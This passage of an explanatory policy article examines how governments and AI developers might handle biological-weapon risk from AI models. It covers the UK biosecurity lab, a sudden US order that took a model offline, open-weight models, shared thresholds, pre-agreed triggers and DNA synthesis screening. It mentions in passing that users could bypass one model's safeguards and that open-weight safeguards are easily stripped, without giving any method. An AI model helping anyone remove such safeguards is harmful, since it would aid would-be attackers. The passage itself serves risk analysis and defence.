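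In autumn 2026, the UK also announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, which Hindustan Times calls the first of its kind. The lab aims to use AI to speed up medical research and to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million. Google DeepMind will work with the lab and plans to give it trusted access to its models.

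The lab could help a great deal if it pays for trials that no single company wants to run. METR estimates that a trial the size of Active Site's costs $1.9 million, so even a small part of the lab's budget would cover several. But up to two-thirds of the money would come from companies whose models the trials would test. Developers will also fund New York's office, but the law requires them to pay, so a company can't withdraw its share after an unwelcome finding. The lab's announced aims don't include deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold.

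### The 90-minute deadline

The US government has shown that it can act without a threshold. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, officials feared that users could bypass its safeguards and reach the abilities of the underlying Mythos model. SecureBio reports that officials raised these concerns informally. The Commerce Department then reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from the model, and Anthropic withdrew it worldwide. The department has since lifted the restriction but can reimpose it.

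The main worry was cyberattacks, but the method was not specific to them. No other public measure so far could have taken a model out of use within a day, and in an emergency that speed might matter more than getting the details right.

The details of the order were poor, though. A company can't check the nationality of all its users in an hour and a half, so an order aimed at some of them removed the model for everyone. Nationality is also a bad guide to who might misuse biology. And because no one had said in advance what would justify a restriction, it was unclear what evidence should end it. SecureBio expects this kind of improvisation to go worse in biology, where officials would understand the danger less well.

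### What open-weight models change

All of this assumes that a developer keeps control of its model. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, so its developer can't add a filter later or withdraw it after a bad test result. RAND evaluated several of these models and found their capabilities quite comparable to those of frontier models. It also found that users can remove the models' safeguards with little difficulty, so the safeguards give little lasting protection.

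Guerra describes getting information out of a model as one small step on a long pathway to an attack, and she doesn't conclude that open models make an attack easy. She also considers them a central part of research. However, open models limit what any one company's threshold can achieve.

Anterola and colleagues allow for this with a multiplier, s, so that

harm under a given kind of release = s × harm under ordinary public access.

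The multiplier s is 1 for a model that the public uses through the company's own servers. It is below 1 if the company admits only vetted users, and it can be above 1 if the weights are open. Using invented values of 0.2 for vetted access and 3 for open weights, a model that would add 100 expected deaths a year under ordinary access would add 20 with vetted users and 300 with open weights. Developers' thresholds mostly describe what a model can do, so all three releases would get the same label.

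An open-weight model can also make other developers' safeguards less useful. Suppose a closed model without filters would add 1,000 expected deaths a year, and filters would stop half of the extra attacks. If no other model gives similar help, the filters prevent 500 expected deaths a year. If an open-weight model already gives attackers 80% of that help, the closed model adds only 200, and its filters prevent at most 100.

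The closed model usually comes first, so its safeguards do the most good before an open model catches up. If that takes nine months, filters that prevent 500 deaths a year prevent about 375 and then lose most of their value. The filters may still be well worth having, especially if others use the nine months to prepare. But the protection a threshold gives is temporary, and a developer can't extend it alone.

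Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic calling safety "a collective action problem" and Google DeepMind acknowledging that its framework works for society only if others provide similar protection. When the Future of Life Institute compared eight developers in November 2025, it listed safety frameworks for only five. It listed none for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, all of which release open-weight models.

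An open release also needs a wider safety margin than a closed one. If better software makes a closed model dangerous six months after its release, the company can respond that day. Before releasing open weights, the developer has to allow for everything people may later learn to do with the model.

### A common minimum

Anterola and colleagues propose that all companies meet the same minimum threshold, measured in the same way, with any company free to be stricter. They fear a race to the bottom, because a company with a vague threshold can release models sooner while claiming to be as careful as its rivals.

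Their best example comes from cybersecurity. In April 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards. Claude Mythos Preview did better on the simulated network attacks, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so the result triggered no requirements. Anthropic still chose to restrict access. A shared minimum standard would have applied to both companies and wouldn't have depended on either one's judgement.

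Experts' public statements show why biology needs a shared definition of a dangerous threshold. In August 2026, Guerra said that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" (quoted in Owens, 2026, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*). Weeks later, Bill Gates warned that AI had crossed several thresholds that year, including one for biological attacks. The two may not disagree, since neither was using an agreed definition.

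Such a floor would be hard to establish because there is no biological test that could measure it and nobody has the power to enforce it. Anterola and colleagues accept that enforcement would need an oversight body that can audit companies and impose consequences. A floor would also do little about open-weight models unless their developers accepted it too.

### Triggers agreed in advance

Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, proposes that governments decide in advance what evidence should trigger which action. In his example, from 2023, bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village, and the national security adviser asked whether to brief the president immediately. Panjabi advised waiting, because his team had already agreed that the trigger was sustained spread between people, and data from nearby hospitals showed no unusual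 rise in cases. Having the rule protected the team from both missing a real emergency and overreacting to a false one.

He suggests three triggers for AI and biology.

| Evidence | Action |
|---|---|
| Somebody without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to need expert judgement | Independent testing of models before release |
| An AI-generated sequence of concern reaches a DNA supplier or an automated laboratory | Watermarking and tracing for biological design tools |
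| Proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires | Wider screening by DNA suppliers, remote-controlled laboratories and makers of benchtop synthesis machines |

These are better triggers than a test score because each concerns the step from knowledge to physical work, where the evidence is weakest. Panjabi wrote shortly after the largest American AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls. His main criticism is that the accord leaves the companies to decide when a risk is serious enough to act on.

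However, the second action on Panjabi's list has to be in place before its trigger can work, because without tracing nobody could reliably tell that a sequence came from an AI model. The first action has much the same problem, since independent testers are the people most likely to find the evidence. Panjabi seems to recognise this, because he wants screening expanded already and complains that a bipartisan Senate bill hasn't advanced since January. It would make more sense to take his actions in advance and use the triggers for something stronger, such as limiting a model to vetted users.

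The triggers also need numbers. In the Active Site trial, four novices with access to models completed the core laboratory sequence, which on its own sounds like the first trigger, but five people without models also completed it. Without a comparison group and an agreed effect size, officials would argue about "substantially reduced" just as developers argue about "significantly".

### Measures that work wherever the line is

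RAND's August 2026 strategy focuses on events at least ten times as bad as COVID-19 and mostly leaves thresholds aside. It sets out nine measures in four lines of defence: controlling access to dangerous information, keeping materials from people who would misuse them, detecting misuse early, and responding to an attack and tracing who did it. Guerra proposes so many because someone can get round any one of them.

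If each of the four lines of defence independently stopped half of all attempts, one attempt in 16 would get through. If an open-weight model made the first line useless, that would rise to one in eight, but the other three lines would still stop most attempts. In practice, the lines aren't independent. Guerra expects safeguards on models to stop a lone attacker but not a state with a weapons programme. For states, she puts more hope in early detection and the fear of being identified.

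DNA synthesis screening is the most developed measure on the list. Suppliers check whether an order matches a sequence of concern and whether the customer is legitimate. Congress hasn't yet made screening compulsory, although the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have signed an open letter asking it to do so. The letter describes screening as one of the "least disruptive biosecurity measures available".

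The attack chain shows why screening is attractive when thresholds are uncertain. In the earlier example, a novice's chance of success rose from 0.003 to 0.12 once models had helped with both information and skill. If screening lowered the chance of getting materials, the third number in that product, from 0.3 to 0.1, the novice's chance of success would fall to 0.04.

- Before the models improve, it lowers the total from 0.003 to 0.001, a drop of 0.002.
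- Afterwards, it lowers the total from 0.12 to 0.04, a drop of 0.08.

The same measure prevents 40 times as much when the danger rises, and nobody has to notice that a threshold has been crossed.

This works only if screening covers nearly every route. When the novice had three routes to materials, each with a 0.3 chance of success, the chance of getting through that stage was about 0.66. Lowering one route to 0.1 reduces that only to 0.56, while lowering all three reduces it to 0.27. This is a strong argument for requiring screening by law rather than relying on some suppliers to do it voluntarily. Screening may also be weaker against new designs than against known agents, so it probably helps more with the danger the lower threshold covers than with the danger the upper one covers.

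Limiting access to biological data could slow ordinary science, and Guerra favours tiers of access so that legitimate researchers can still get the most sensitive datasets. Disease surveillance and faster vaccines don't have this drawback, and they would be useful in a natural pandemic even if no AI model ever helped an attacker. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) recommends investing in both, along with better ways to trace an attack to its source.

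### If the danger rose suddenly

Suppose a new model raises novices' success rate on a hard series of laboratory steps from 5% to 25%. Models already score near the top on the question sets, so these don't reveal the increase, and nobody has run a trial. The table shows when each measure could first make a difference.

| Measure | When it could first make a difference |
|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | When a developer or an employee notices and reports the danger, or after harm has occurred |
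| EU code | Before release, if the developer's margin allowed for a jump |
| Government testing | Before release, if the testers had access and measured practical help |
| A common minimum threshold | After experts had revised their estimates, probably months later |
| Panjabi's triggers | When a trial ended or a suspicious order turned up |
| An emergency restriction | Within hours of someone noticing, but never for open weights |
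| DNA synthesis screening | Immediately, if it was already compulsory |

The two state laws work slowly here because crossing a threshold is not in itself a reportable incident. A developer has to report actual harm within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, which would help officials respond to an attack but not prevent it. Large developers must also send summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. Those summaries contain only what the developer has found, so in this example they would be falsely reassuring.

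Most of the other measures also take effect only after somebody notices that a model has crossed a threshold. Better trials would reveal this sooner, and agreeing on triggers in advance would reduce argument about how to respond. With both, a government could limit a model to vetted users for a fixed period while a trial ran, a far more sensible use of emergency restrictions than the Commerce Department made in June. It could not restrict an open-weight model this way after release, so the defences would have to be in place beforehand.
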